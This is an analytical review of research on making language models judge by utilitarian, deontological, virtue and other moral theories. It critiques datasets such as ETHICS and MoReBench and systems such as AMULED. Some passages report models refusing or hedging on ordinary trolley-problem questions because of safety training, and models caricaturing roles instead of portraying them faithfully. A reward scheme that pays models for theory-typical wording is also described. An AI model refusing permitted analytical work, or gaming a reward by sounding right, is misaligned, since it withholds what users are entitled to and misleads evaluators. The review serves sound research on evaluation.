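For *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, two academic philosophers relabelled 100 random examples from each of the utilitarian, deontological and virtue subsets. They disagreed with 19 per cent of the utilitarian labels, and found that 17 per cent of the utilitarian examples and 8 per cent of the deontological ones needed more context. Another 18 per cent of the deontological examples could be answered without ethical reasoning, just by knowing what is physically impossible. An evaluator that agreed perfectly with the philosophers would have scored 81 per cent on their utilitarian sample. Above roughly that level, a higher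 score may only show that an evaluator imitates the crowdworkers better.

ETHICS also has few conflict cases, because Hendrycks and colleagues excluded ambiguous dilemmas and told workers to avoid divisive topics such as mercy killing. This suited their aim of measuring knowledge of shared values. They described the dataset as large enough to test a pretrained model's understanding of ethics but too small to teach it ethics soundly. Designers who train per-theory evaluators on ETHICS are therefore using it for a task it was not meant for.

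The dataset includes safeguards against reliance on cue words. Many examples come in pairs with similar wording and different labels, and a "hard" test set contains the items on which two small models had the highest losses. The accuracy of a third model, BERT-base, on common-sense items fell from 86.5 per cent on the standard test to 48.7 per cent on the hard one, slightly worse than guessing. Part of that fall was inevitable because the hard items were chosen to defeat similar models, but the result still suggests that a high score on the standard test can depend on shallow patterns.

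### A complete module trained on ETHICS

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) built an early example of a complete moral-uncertainty module with learned evaluators. They trained three copies of the language model DeBERTa-v3-large, one each on the utilitarian, deontological and virtue subsets of ETHICS, and gave the three theories equal credence. Support in a survey of philosophers was also fairly even, at 32 per cent for consequentialism, 31 per cent for deontology and 37 per cent for virtue ethics.

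Because the subsets have different formats, the evaluators score an act in different ways:

- The utilitarian evaluator reads a description of the act and returns a number, which the module uses directly.
- The deontological evaluator reads "I am a human" followed by the act. This copies the format of the ETHICS examples about roles. The score is the probability that the act is permissible.
- The virtue evaluator reads the act with each of 695 character traits. The module takes the likeliest trait and looks up how positive or negative the word is in SenticNet, a resource for analysing sentiment. That sentiment is the score.

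The module then divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, to put them on a comparable scale, and adds them up.

These conversions use the evaluators for judgements that their training labels don't cover. The ETHICS examples about roles pair a specific job, such as teaching at a high school, with a possible duty, such as giving students feedback, but being human is a much vaguer role. The virtue labels record which trait an act shows, but not whether a virtuous person would do it. The rating of the trait as good or bad comes from SenticNet, so ordinary attitudes to a word directly affect the score. The score can also be unstable. If "brave" and "reckless" were almost equally likely for some act, a small change in wording could turn a good score into a bad one.

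Takeshita and colleagues tested each evaluator on its own ETHICS subset and on short items from the common-sense subset. Three philosophy PhD students also judged, for 20 pairs of common-sense items, whether each output suited its theory.

| Evaluator | Own ETHICS subset (standard / hard test) | Common-sense items | Outputs the PhD students accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 81.6% / 73.6% | 76.5% | 12 of 12 |
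| Deontological | 78.0% / 59.4% | 71.5% | 13 of 15 |
| Virtue | 76.3% / 50.9% | 77.1% | 17 of 17 |
| All three combined | – | 82.3% | – |

The scores in the second column are not comparable with one another, because guessing would score 50 per cent on the utilitarian subset but only about 6 per cent on the deontological one and 8 per cent on the virtue one. In the latter two, a model must get a whole group of related examples right. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the common-sense items. None of the evaluators had trained on those items, although the researchers used 1,000 others from the same subset to choose the utilitarian evaluator's cut-off between right and wrong.

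### Why these results don't show faithfulness

A high score on an ETHICS subset shows that an evaluator predicts the crowdworkers' labels, which are a poor substitute for correct answers. The other two results need more discussion because they seem to test the evaluators on something beyond their training.

The common-sense items are ordinary cases, so an evaluator would do well on them whether it applied the moral theory faithfully or only followed common sense. The 23.5 per cent of items that the utilitarian evaluator missed are also hard to interpret, because some might reflect disagreements between utilitarianism and common sense, while others might be plain errors.

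The combined module's higher accuracy also doesn't show whether the evaluators are faithful to their theories. If three evaluators with these accuracies made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 84 per cent of the time, so the module's 82.3 per cent is roughly what we would expect from three noisy estimates of common-sense morality. But three faithful evaluators that departed from common sense on different items could produce a similar gain.

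The PhD students' judgements come closer to a test of faithfulness, because people with relevant training considered each theory separately. However, the items came from the common-sense test set, which contains no dilemmas. The researchers also showed the students answers from Delphi, a model trained on common-sense judgements, which could have served as a control. The students agreed with 13 of 16 of Delphi's answers, compared with 14 of 16 for the combined module. If they had also been asked whether Delphi's answers suited utilitarianism, a high rate of acceptance would have shown that these items could not distinguish a utilitarian model from a common-sense one. The students also judged the outputs they were shown without first writing their own verdicts.

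The samples are also small. An evaluator whose true rate of acceptable outputs was 73.5 per cent would still get 12 out of 12 about one time in 40, so the exact 95 per cent interval for the utilitarian evaluator runs from about 74 to 100 per cent. The interval for 13 of 15 is about 60 to 98 per cent, and for 17 of 17 about 80 to 100. These intervals account only for chance. A larger sample of the same easy items would narrow them but would not make the test better at detecting contamination.

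Takeshita and colleagues disclose most of these limitations. They say that nonspecialists created ETHICS, that its labels do not follow the theories directly, and that the utilitarian labels cover only the person in the sentence. They used it because it was the only dataset based on ethical theories. They also acknowledge that their experiments were small and did not include moral dilemmas.

They do not regard the correlation with common sense as a defect, however, because people would not want to use an evaluator that differed from common sense too much. But they also think the agreement should not be perfect, since the advantage of using a theory is that it can correct common sense. They leave open how much correlation is right.

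This is a reasonable argument about what makes a system acceptable to its users, but not a reason to want more correlation in an evaluator than its theory implies. A designer who wants the module's decisions to stay close to common sense can include common-sense morality as another view with its own credence, which makes its influence explicit and adjustable. Takeshita and colleagues themselves note that the method can combine models that are not based on a theory.

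### Why a probability is not choiceworthiness

The deontological score in this module is a class probability, and a petty wrong can be easier to classify than a grave one.

The common-sense classifiers that Hendrycks and colleagues trained show that the probability a classifier assigns to an act being wrong can be a poor measure of how wrong the act is. BERT-base gave "I kicked my dog" a 99.7 per cent probability of being wrong, and gave converting human bodies into atoms for paperclips 97 per cent. The second figure dropped to 59 per cent when the narrator had been asked to make as many paperclips as possible and "complied". A module that treated these probabilities as degrees of wrongness would rank kicking a dog as worse than turning people into paperclips.

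Takeshita and colleagues recognise that a probability is not itself choiceworthiness. For theories that only rank options, they propose using only the order of the probabilities. Each option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. This avoids treating 97 per cent as a quantity of wrongness, but the order still comes from the probabilities, so the dog would still rank as worse than the paperclips.

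With a cut-off of 0.5, acts with probabilities of wrongness of 0.8 and 0.6 both count simply as wrong. This suits a theory that only divides acts into permissible and impermissible, since all forbidden acts then rank equally. If the designer's version of deontology treats some violations as worse than others, specialists have to label how serious each violation is, because the evaluator cannot recover that information from yes-or-no labels.

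### Newer data

Researchers still use ETHICS to represent the theories. *Where Paths Split* (2026) keeps the labels of its utilitarian subset but changes the question to which situation is more pleasant "from a utilitarian perspective". Recent models score much higher on ETHICS than those from 2020, which shows that they predict the same labels better. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), Qwen3.5-27B scored around 0.9 out of 1 in English on two of the subsets.

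Takeshita and Rzepka (2025), in *JETHICS*, followed the ETHICS method to collect about 78,000 Japanese examples, again from crowdworkers. Agreement between workers on the utilitarian examples was very low, with a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Takeshita and Rzepka attribute this to workers' differing ideas of well-being. They excluded the most disputed examples, but the rest are still labelled by comparing the well-being in two situations, not by which act utilitarianism requires.

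*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* asked annotators to judge behaviour by its total benefit and, separately, by rules. They rated moral acceptability on a six-point scale, so the labels give some indication of degree. The paper used these ratings to check judgements combined from several language models.

Other projects improve the training cases. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used a language model to extract 185 conflicts between two duties from classical works and translate them into logical statements. A solver then checked whether the agent could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 conflicts passed. Each conflict that passed was paired with five ethical frameworks, making 780 training prompts. The solver's check confirms that the duties conflict as the model formalised them, but it doesn't establish which duty each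 theory would favour.

Each dilemma in *Geometry of Values* (2026) is a conflict between two of three principles: honesty, fairness and respect for autonomy. A stated ranking of the two determines the label. Labelling this way removes most of the doubt about the correct label. It would suit a simple deontological theory with ranked duties, but few of the theories philosophers defend are that simple.

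*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) fills the most obvious gap in ETHICS by providing a set of conflict cases with a verdict for each theory. An and Du started with 680 two-option scenarios on which human annotators had disagreed. In 171 of them, the utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical verdicts were not all the same. In one of these, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and the other two are to refuse.

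They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for each theory. Each copy earned 3 points for choosing the labelled act, lost 1 for choosing the other, and could earn up to 2 more for using words associated with the theory. A right choice without those words therefore earned more than a wrong choice with many of them, but the training still rewarded the model for sounding like the theory.

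An and Du tested the models on 50 new conflict cases without naming any theory. They converted agreement with the three theories into shares that add up to 1, so the shares are not accuracies. Utilitarianism's share rose from 0.207 to 0.964 after utilitarian training, and deontology's rose from 0.207 to 0.657 after deontological training. The untrained model already leaned towards virtue ethics, with a share of 0.586, and training on virtue ethics did not increase it. The shares reported for the trained models are the best they reached on these 50 cases during training, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

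The change in verdicts is much better evidence than a score on everyday items, but it is still uncertain what the models learned. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, wrote all the theory labels from instructions and examples for each theory. If its utilitarian verdicts are too cautious, the trained model will learn the same caution, and the test will count it as correct.

Training can also follow a written statement of a theory. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* had a large language model revise answers to harmful requests according to consequentialist, Kantian or virtue-ethical principles, then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B on each theory's revisions. The copies came to agree with statements typical of their own theory. This agreement is only weak evidence of how they would judge cases, because a model can endorse a principle without applying it. The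 training data also included many requests, such as one for advice on robbing a shop, that an assistant should normally refuse under all three theories.

Theory-specific reward models are harder to find. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) uses the Bradley–Terry method to train a reward model for self-driving cars on annotators' choices of the more "ethically appropriate" of two manoeuvres. Because the annotators' question doesn't specify a theory, the model learns their own mixture of moral views. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (2026) reports 89 per cent accuracy for a classifier that identifies which normative theory a case fits, but this doesn't measure whether the classifier can judge the case by that theory.

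There seems to be no published reward model trained on comparisons that specialists made strictly within one theory. The 171 scenarios in *MoralReason* would be a practical place to start. Specialists could relabel them without seeing Claude's verdicts, and comparing the two sets of labels would also show how often a language model's account of each theory differs from the specialists'.

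## Prompting one language model to judge as each theory

A prompted persona needs no theory-labelled data, and the designer can revise it by editing a few sentences. But the model has to fill in whatever the instructions leave out, and its base disposition can influence how it does so.

### What the prompt supplies

A persona prompt can include a theory's name, a definition, a list of principles and worked examples, but some prompts contain little more than the name. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, told 14 models that they were ethics experts guided by a named philosophy, such as deontology or altruism, and gave them 27 trolley problems to answer. The name alone doesn't specify a version of the theory, so each model could apply any version or mix several. Ding and colleagues compared the answers with public votes, but that comparison cannot show whether a model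 applied the theory it was given.

Defining a theory in the prompt rules out some versions of it, and listing its principles rules out more. But principles can conflict, and the model's judgment then depends on which it weights most. Worked examples can show how to settle such conflicts and can fix the scale by showing what sort of act should score 0.3. However, the model may copy a superficial pattern from the examples, such as always scoring lies low.

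Even with a detailed prompt, the model must apply the theory itself by noticing the relevant facts, predicting consequences and turning a judgement into a number. For example, a prompt might define utilitarianism as choosing the act that produces the most well-being, and then ask about a surgeon who could secretly let one patient die to save two others. A model with a strong disposition against killing could predict a huge loss of public trust in hospitals and conclude that utilitarianism forbids the act. Its answer would read like ordinary utilitarian reasoning, so a reader could miss the bias in its prediction.

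### AMULED

*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) presents AMULED, a complete system built from prompted evaluators. It uses one language model, GPT-4o-mini, to represent five "moral clusters": consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics.

All five evaluators receive the same long description of 21 theories, grouped into five clusters. A line at the end of the prompt selects the persona by assigning a credence to each cluster. For the virtue evaluator, virtue ethics gets 1.0 and the other clusters get 0.0. Each evaluator therefore has to disregard four of the five clusters described in its prompt.

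The consequentialist and deontological clusters also contain theories that disagree, so neither is specific enough to serve as an answer key. The consequentialist cluster includes classical utilitarianism, rule utilitarianism and ethical egoism, the view that people should act in their own interest. A classical utilitarian and an egoist would give opposite advice to someone who could save a stranger by making a great personal sacrifice. The deontological cluster combines rights, divine commands, Kant's theory and Ross's duties.

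The model reasons in writing and then gives each available action a belief between 0 and 1, with the beliefs adding up to 1. These beliefs can show a preference between actions but not how good the actions are, since two excellent options would get 0.5 each and so would two terrible ones.

AMULED combines the five sets of beliefs into one number per action, which is used as a reward for a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error. The agent has already learned its basic task, and a penalty discourages it from moving too far from the behaviour it learned there while it learns from the new reward.

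Dubey and colleagues tested the system on two toy tasks:

- In Finding Milk, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to reach some milk in as few steps as possible. The grid also holds 11 babies, five crying and six asleep. Moving onto a crying baby's square soothes the baby, and moving onto a sleeping baby's square wakes it. There are 3,432 shortest routes, so the robot can usually choose between several without losing time.
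- In Driving and Rescuing, a car travels for 300 time steps on a five-lane road with slower traffic. Elderly women are trapped in some of the lanes, and the car rescues them by driving through their positions. It should avoid collisions, rescue as many women as possible and change lanes as little as possible.

They also ran an ablation (removing parts of a system to see what each contributes) by training agents on the beliefs of one cluster at a time. Another agent learned from the same model, which they instructed to "behave as a moral agent" without giving it any credences. They measured each agent's behaviour over 50 episodes.

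### AMULED's results as tests of faithfulness

Dubey and colleagues did not compare any cluster with an independent answer key, but they suggest that ethicists could check the system's decisions against the philosophical frameworks in future work. Their measures count steps, babies, rescues, collisions and lane changes, and they judge every cluster by the same standard of good performance. Even the "human feedback" they used for comparison came from programmed rules that favoured these goals.

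Moral theories also probably agree about Finding Milk, since it is hard to think of one that favours waking a baby when an equally short route avoids it. The prompt tells every persona to consider whether a move disturbs sleeping babies or soothes crying ones, so an evaluator could do well by following the task description and ignoring its theory.

The driving task produced larger differences between clusters. The consequentialist agent stayed in its lane more and rescued fewer women than the others. This looks unfaithful, since a utilitarian should care a great deal about rescues. The driving prompt that Dubey and colleagues print doesn't mention any downside to changing lanes, and a rescue seems to have almost none when the next lane is clear.

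But there are other explanations. The prompt describes avoiding collisions as the primary objective, and a cautious utilitarian might expect a crash to do more harm than a missed rescue. Ethical egoism or rule utilitarianism may have influenced the answers. The measured behaviour is also that of the trained agent, which had already learned some behaviour of its own, so it might differ from the language model's judgments.

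A shared underlying tendency towards caution does not fully explain the result either, because it should have affected all five clusters. It could explain the result only if it influenced the consequentialist persona more than the others.

A small set of road states with known correct answers would have helped to separate these possibilities. For example, when a woman is within reach in the next lane and no car is nearby, classical utilitarianism favours changing lanes. If the consequentialist evaluator still assigned most of its belief to going straight, the fault would lie in the evaluator's theory, its prompt or its reading of the scene, not in the agent's training.

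In Finding Milk, the agent given the "moral agent" instruction behaved very differently from the clusters, waking more babies and soothing fewer. The wording of the prompt affected the evaluator, but the experiment doesn't show that each persona applied its own theory. Waking more babies is not a recognisable moral position, and the line of credences may have just made the model attend more to the babies. That would resemble Xu and Sun's finding that steering vectors mostly conveyed a general request to apply some ethical framework.

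This instruction is also not a clean no-theory baseline. According to the appendix, Dubey and colleagues replaced only the sentence that lists the credences. The prompt apparently still contained the long description of the five clusters and a closing request to reason using the credences, which it no longer listed.

A third result is that GPT-4o-mini was not always competent at choosing moves. It sometimes identified a sleeping baby to the right and noted that waking it would go against its moral goals, then moved right anyway to get closer to the milk. Moving up would have brought it just as close without waking anyone. The larger GPT-4o handled a similar prompt better.

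The written reasoning suggests that the evaluator identified the right moral consideration but failed to connect it to the right move. The moves alone might suggest instead that it gave speed more weight than its theory allowed. These two faults need different remedies, because a better definition of care ethics won't help a model read a grid. A designer can test for a spatial error by stating the result of each move in the prompt, for example that moving right wakes a baby and moving up does not. If the verdicts then match the theory, the problem was in reading the grid. The driving prompt already does roughly this, since it specifies which lanes would lead to a collision or a rescue.

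The choice of base model raises a related problem. Dubey and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini over Mistral NeMo and two sizes of Llama 3.1 because it did best overall on the tasks' goals. This is sensible for building a useful robot, but the goals are the same for every cluster, so the comparison could favor a model that ignores its assigned theory and does what most people would want.

### Automated Parliaments

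*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023), an earlier proposal, describes a moral parliament whose delegates represent deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate consists of three models. The generator writes an answer to a moral question, the modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers, and the evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1 by how well they fit the delegate's theory. After the other delegates' modifiers have rewritten each answer, the parliament picks the one with the highest credence-weighted score.

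The evaluators also provide the training signal. A generator learns to write answers that its own evaluator scores highly. A modifier's reward depends on its own evaluator's score and on the total score from all the delegates, with a bonus for producing the winning answer. It gets the full bonus only if its own evaluator's score is above a threshold, so that it cannot win by abandoning its theory to please the other delegates. This safeguard works only if the evaluator is faithful to the theory. If the deontological evaluator's scores reflect the base model's leanings instead, training will push the whole delegation toward those leanings.

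Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers to moral questions, with scores that people had picked for each of the three theories, then asked them to score 20 new answers under each theory. As a baseline, they asked the same chatbots for a single score per answer, without examples. With examples and separate scores, total squared error fell from 4.60 to 2.98 for Claude, from 12.23 to 3.39 for Bard, and from 10.6 to 3.78 for ChatGPT.

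The baseline was bound to do badly because it gave a single score for all three theories, even when their expected scores differed. One test answer is that people should not lie even when it hurts nobody. The expected scores are 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. Even the best single score, about 0.63, has a total squared error of 0.45 on this item. The baseline also lacked the worked examples, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of scoring each theory on its own.

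It is more useful to compare the evaluators' errors with the differences between the theories. Spread over 60 scores, the totals imply a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.22 to 0.25. In the 40 worked examples, the root-mean-square difference between the deontological and virtue scores is about 0.27. An evaluator that copied the deontological scores would therefore have represented virtue ethics reasonably well by this measure. The utilitarian scores differ more from both, so they offer a better test, but Ouwerx and colleagues report only the combined error.

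Some of the expected scores are also doubtful. Rejecting the death penalty has an expected score of 0.1 for utilitarianism, but a utilitarian's verdict depends on whether executions prevent crime, and the item doesn't include that information. Still, this was a comparison with scores that people chose for each theory, and AMULED has no such comparison.

### The framing of the role

Researchers can prompt a model for its own view, for someone else's, or for what would persuade a third person. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters. They prompted 12 language models to endorse or reject utilitarianism, deontology or one of five broader moral concerns, such as care and respect for authority. The models then responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social axis.

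In three of the framings, the prompt conveyed the moral view through answers to a questionnaire. For utilitarianism and deontology, the answers were judgements on dilemmas based on historical events. The prompt attributed these answers to the model, to another person whose politics the model had to predict, or to a voter whom the model had to win over as a political strategist. In the fourth framing, the prompt stated that the model strongly endorsed or rejected the view.

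The table shows how far models moved on the political map, on average, between rejecting and endorsing a view. It also shows how consistent their direction was, where 1 means they all moved the same way and a value close to 0 means their directions cancelled out.

| Framing | Utilitarianism: distance | Utilitarianism: consistency | Deontology: distance | Deontology: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
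| The model's own questionnaire answers | 3.67 | 0.75 | 3.07 | 0.36 |
| Another person's answers | 5.37 | 0.70 | 2.60 | 0.32 |
| Answers of a voter to win over | 6.08 | 0.93 | 4.56 | 0.24 |
| A direct statement of the view | 3.31 | 0.22 | 4.01 | 0.44 |

The framing mattered a great deal for utilitarianism. Models moved further when the view was presented as somebody else's, and furthest when trying to appeal to a voter. The direct statement moved them almost as far as their own questionnaire answers did, but in much less consistent directions. This may be because the name let each model choose its own idea of utilitarianism, whereas the questionnaire gave them all the same judgements to work from.

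Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the models' brief reasons drew on the assigned view. Utilitarian reasons averaged 3.3 in the first person and 4.3 in the third, which gives some support for having a utilitarian evaluator describe a third person's view. They suggest that the model's own values may influence its reasons in the first person. But deontological reasons fell from 2.1 in the first person to 1.7 in the third. They suggest that deontology is hard to convey through a few questionnaire items because it includes many different duties.

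A tendency to agree with everything cannot explain the political shifts, because models that endorsed the statements about care moved left on economics, while those that endorsed the statements about authority moved right. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* addresses the same worry with a test in which the right answer for a persona is to agree with about half of the statements and disagree with the rest.

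The larger concern is that political answers are not verdicts of a moral theory, since two utilitarians can disagree about taxes because they expect different effects. Yuan and colleagues also surveyed 100 people and found that those who favoured utilitarian judgements were somewhat further right and more authoritarian than the rest, which matches the direction of the models' shift. The models may therefore be reproducing associations between moral and political views without working out what utilitarianism implies. The voter framing may encourage this, since the model has to say what would appeal to a certain kind of person. A bigger shift is therefore no reason to prefer a framing, and a designer should choose by testing each one against the answer key.

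Model size also mattered. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest, with 7 billion parameters, stayed closest to its default answers. The 32-billion-parameter model changed its answers most, and the 72-billion-parameter model generally fell in between. A framing that works with one base model may need retesting on another.

### Views the model would normally reject

A language model prompted to judge as a utilitarian sometimes has to approve of lying or killing, which conflicts with its safety training. It might refuse, or it might accept the role but give judgments that a utilitarian would not.

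Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, studied the second possibility in fiction. They asked language models to play 800 characters, divided equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Other language models scored the portrayals, deducting points for each inconsistency with the character's description. Average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

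The models often replaced a villain's actual faults with more obvious ones. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 had to play two scheming rulers who test each other through charm and suspicion, but it produced a shouting match with physical threats. An evaluator could fail similarly by caricaturing a theory it would normally reject. A caricatured utilitarian who enjoys sacrificing people might pass a quick inspection because its verdicts differ so much from the base model's.

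Two changes to the prompting did not help much. Villains scored 2.61 when the prompt addressed the model as the character and 2.60 when it described playing a role. Letting models reason before they answered slightly lowered the scores for egoists and villains. A model's rank as a general chatbot was also a poor predictor of how well it played villains. GLM-4.6 played them best but was tenth on the chatbot ranking that Yi and colleagues used.

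Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but they did not compare the same model with and without it. Manipulative characters may simply be harder to write than kind ones, and the language models that did the scoring may have been biased.

It is also unclear how far the finding applies to moral theories. A utilitarian who lies to save lives is less like a villain than like the flawed but good characters, who include well-intentioned people using questionable methods. That group's scores were almost as high as the paragons'. The largest drop came with characters who put their own interests first, so the finding is a greater worry for a persona based on ethical egoism, one of the theories in AMULED's consequentialist cluster.

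Refusals can mislead in a different way. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) re-examined a finding that GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers to the trolley problem. The original prompt asked "Should I...?", which triggered safety refusals. When Himmelreich asked whether the act was morally permissible, GPT-4o and the three other OpenAI models he tested all tended to give utilitarian answers. On the footbridge version, where saving five people means pushing someone to their death, the reasoning models were generally more utilitarian than the others but still often refused or gave non-utilitarian answers.

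These models had no assigned theory, but a designer could easily make the same mistake with a persona. If a module treats a refusal as a vote for doing nothing, a utilitarian evaluator that refuses to discuss killing will look like a deontologist. The designer should record refusals separately and ask what the theory implies about the act, without seeming to ask for advice. Ding and colleagues avoided missing answers by telling models that they must choose. But a forced choice may reflect the base disposition rather than the theory, so it needs checking against the answer key like any other verdict.

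## Checking the reasons an evaluator gives and the stability of its verdicts

An evaluator can reach the right verdict by the wrong reasoning. Suppose a utilitarian evaluator considers whether a nurse should keep a promise to a patient when keeping it would be better for everyone. The evaluator correctly says that she should, but its reason is that promises are binding whatever the consequences. That is a deontological reason, and the evaluator will probably get the verdict wrong when breaking a promise would do more good. Checking verdicts alone would reveal this problem only in cases where the two theories disagree, but checking reasons reveals it even when they agree. Repeated trials also show whether a verdict changes between runs or with the wording of the question.

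An evaluator's reasons are useful evidence only if they have some connection with its verdict. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 30 dilemmas by replacing the reasoning that three models had written before answering with reasoning by human experts. The models changed their choice in 81 to 92 per cent of cases when the experts argued for the opposite action, but in only 1 to 10 per cent when the experts argued for the action the model had already chosen. Written reasoning can therefore have a large effect on a verdict, though a base disposition could still affect the verdict by shaping the reasoning that a model writes for itself.

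### Grading reasons with expert rubrics

*MoReBench* includes MoReBench-Theory, a set of 150 scenarios for testing whether models can reason under an assigned theory. The set has 30 scenarios for each of five theories: Kantian deontology, Benthamite act utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics, and two theories based on agreement. Under Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Under Gauthier's contractarianism, the moral rules are those that rational, self-interested people would accept after bargaining with one another.

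Philosophy specialists, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates, wrote a rubric for each scenario. They had to reason only from the assigned theory, and a second specialist reviewed each rubric. A rubric lists at least 20 yes-or-no criteria, weighted from −3 to +3. A response scores from 0 to 100, according to how much of the total weight it earns by meeting the positive criteria and avoiding the negative ones.

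The models received the scenario, the theory's name and a paragraph defining the theory. The definitions are not always strict. The "Benthamite" one allows well-being to mean happiness, satisfied preferences or fulfilled needs, although Bentham counted only pleasure and pain.

A language model, GPT-oss-120b, decided whether each response met each criterion. On 100 scenarios from the main, theory-neutral part of the benchmark, it agreed with one expert's decisions about as well as a second expert did (77 and 75, where 100 is perfect agreement). It was also one of the 14 models tested, so it graded its own answers.

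The table gives average scores, with the lowest and highest model scores in brackets. A thinking trace is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer.

| Theory | Thinking traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 (44.6–75.4) | 77.4 (70.4–81.3) |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | 64.8 (33.3–79.0) | 76.0 (66.4–81.8) |
| Scanlonian contractualism | 62.6 (41.3–72.0) | 73.1 (62.9–79.4) |
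| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0 (27.9–74.7) | 73.5 (63.6–78.5) |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | 56.7 (27.3–72.2) | 68.8 (55.0–78.3) |

Trace scores vary widely partly because developers of closed models tend to release a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself. Three Gemini models had the three lowest trace scores under every theory. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 35.0 for its traces but 73.4 for its final answers, which is close to the average for all models. Scores for final answers are the better guide for a designer whose module will use only those answers.

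Chiu and colleagues found that trace scores differed significantly between theories (F(4,52) = 19.71, p < 0.001), with models scoring higher on the Kantian and Benthamite rubrics than on the Aristotelian and Gauthierian ones. They suggest this may be because Kantian and utilitarian ideas are common in academic writing, or because training on human preferences favours them.

The gap could also arise because the Gauthierian rubrics are stricter, since each theory had its own scenarios and criteria. The significance test can't rule this out. Its 52 degrees of freedom (13 × 4) come from comparing 14 models across five theories, so it treats the models as the sample and the rubrics as fixed. The result suggests that other models would also score lower on these Gauthierian rubrics, but not that the gap would persist with new rubrics.

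The models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. Chiu and colleagues' project page lists its leaderboard as "coming soon". Philosophy Bench, a newer test described in The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, gives recent models 100 dilemmas, and three language models score the responses by majority vote. It measures whether a model leans towards consequentialism or deontology, so it is closer to a no-theory baseline than to a test of how well a model follows an assigned theory.

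### What a rubric score leaves out

A response can mention every consideration on a rubric and still end with the base model's verdict. A "utilitarian" answer might count the lives at stake, estimate the long-term effects and treat everyone's interests equally, then conclude without much explanation that killing is wrong. It would lose few points if the rubric gave little weight to the conclusion.

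One of the theory-neutral rubrics shows how small that weight can be. Its scenario is a Himalayan expedition that must decide whether to continue when a climber shows signs of altitude sickness. Stating a clear conclusion either way earns 3 of the 51 available points. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 such scenarios, the two sets' average scores, 53 and 55 out of 100, did not differ significantly.

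This suits a benchmark meant to accept more than one conclusion, but it is a weakness in a test of faithfulness, at least where the theory implies a single verdict. The theory rubrics may give the conclusion more weight, but the published scores do not include a separate figure for it. A designer should therefore record the verdict as well as the rubric score. An answer with good utilitarian reasons and an anti-utilitarian verdict deserves particular attention, because the base disposition may have determined the verdict.

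Rubric scores also seem to reveal little about a model's moral leanings. Chiu and colleagues compared scores on the main benchmark with how highly each model ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and care, and found no significant correlations. But the comparison covered only 14 models, so it could have missed moderate correlations.

The most informative comparison would grade each answer under both its own theory's rubric and another theory's, as in a cross-scoring table. Chiu and colleagues report no such scores. The figures below illustrate possible results.

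| Instructions given to the model (illustrative figures) | Score on Kantian rubric | Score on Benthamite rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Reason as a Kantian | 66 | 60 |
| Reason as a Benthamite | 59 | 65 |
| No theory named | 61 | 61 |

The scores of 66 and 65 are close to the published averages for traces. But the model scores 61 on both rubrics without an assigned theory, so the instructions add only 5 points on the Kantian rubric and 4 on the Benthamite one. Most of each score is credit for what any careful answer would include. If each set of answers had scored 25 on the other theory's rubric, the 66 and 65 would be good evidence that the model was reasoning differently under each theory.

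Xu and Sun rated every answer for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, but the ratings were a language model's overall judgments and were not based on criteria that experts had written for each scenario. To make the full comparison with MoReBench-Theory, specialists would have to write a second rubric for each scenario. The no-theory row needs no new rubrics, because a designer can run the model on the 150 scenarios without naming a theory and grade the answers with the existing rubrics.

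### The halo problem

A halo effect occurs when a good overall impression raises the ratings of separate qualities. In a test of moral reasoning, a fluent or thorough answer may score well under every theory. Rubrics that list considerations are especially vulnerable to this, because a longer answer has more chances to mention each one.

The two Claude models in the MoReBench-Theory results wrote the shortest final answers and had the lowest overall scores. Chiu and colleagues also report a length-corrected score, which is the original score per 1,000 characters, based on average answer length. This correction moves Claude Sonnet 4 from last place to first. The correction is too severe to be decisive, since it halves the score of any answer that is twice as long, however much the extra text adds. But because the ranking changes so much when length is corrected for, it is weak evidence of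 which model reasons best.

The scores for the experts' arguments raise the same concern. The experts' best work averaged 53 to 55, while the models' final answers on the main benchmark averaged 72. The experts were limited to about 500 words, and the models wrote much more. The comparison is rough because the experts covered 30 scenarios and the models covered 500, but it would be surprising if every model tested reasoned better than trained philosophers.

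The published Kantian and Benthamite scores for final answers are also strongly correlated across the 14 models, at about 0.92. This could be a halo effect, in which the evaluator's overall impression of an answer influences its score under either theory, or models that follow instructions well may be able to represent both theories well. Only scoring each answer under the other theory's rubric could distinguish these explanations.

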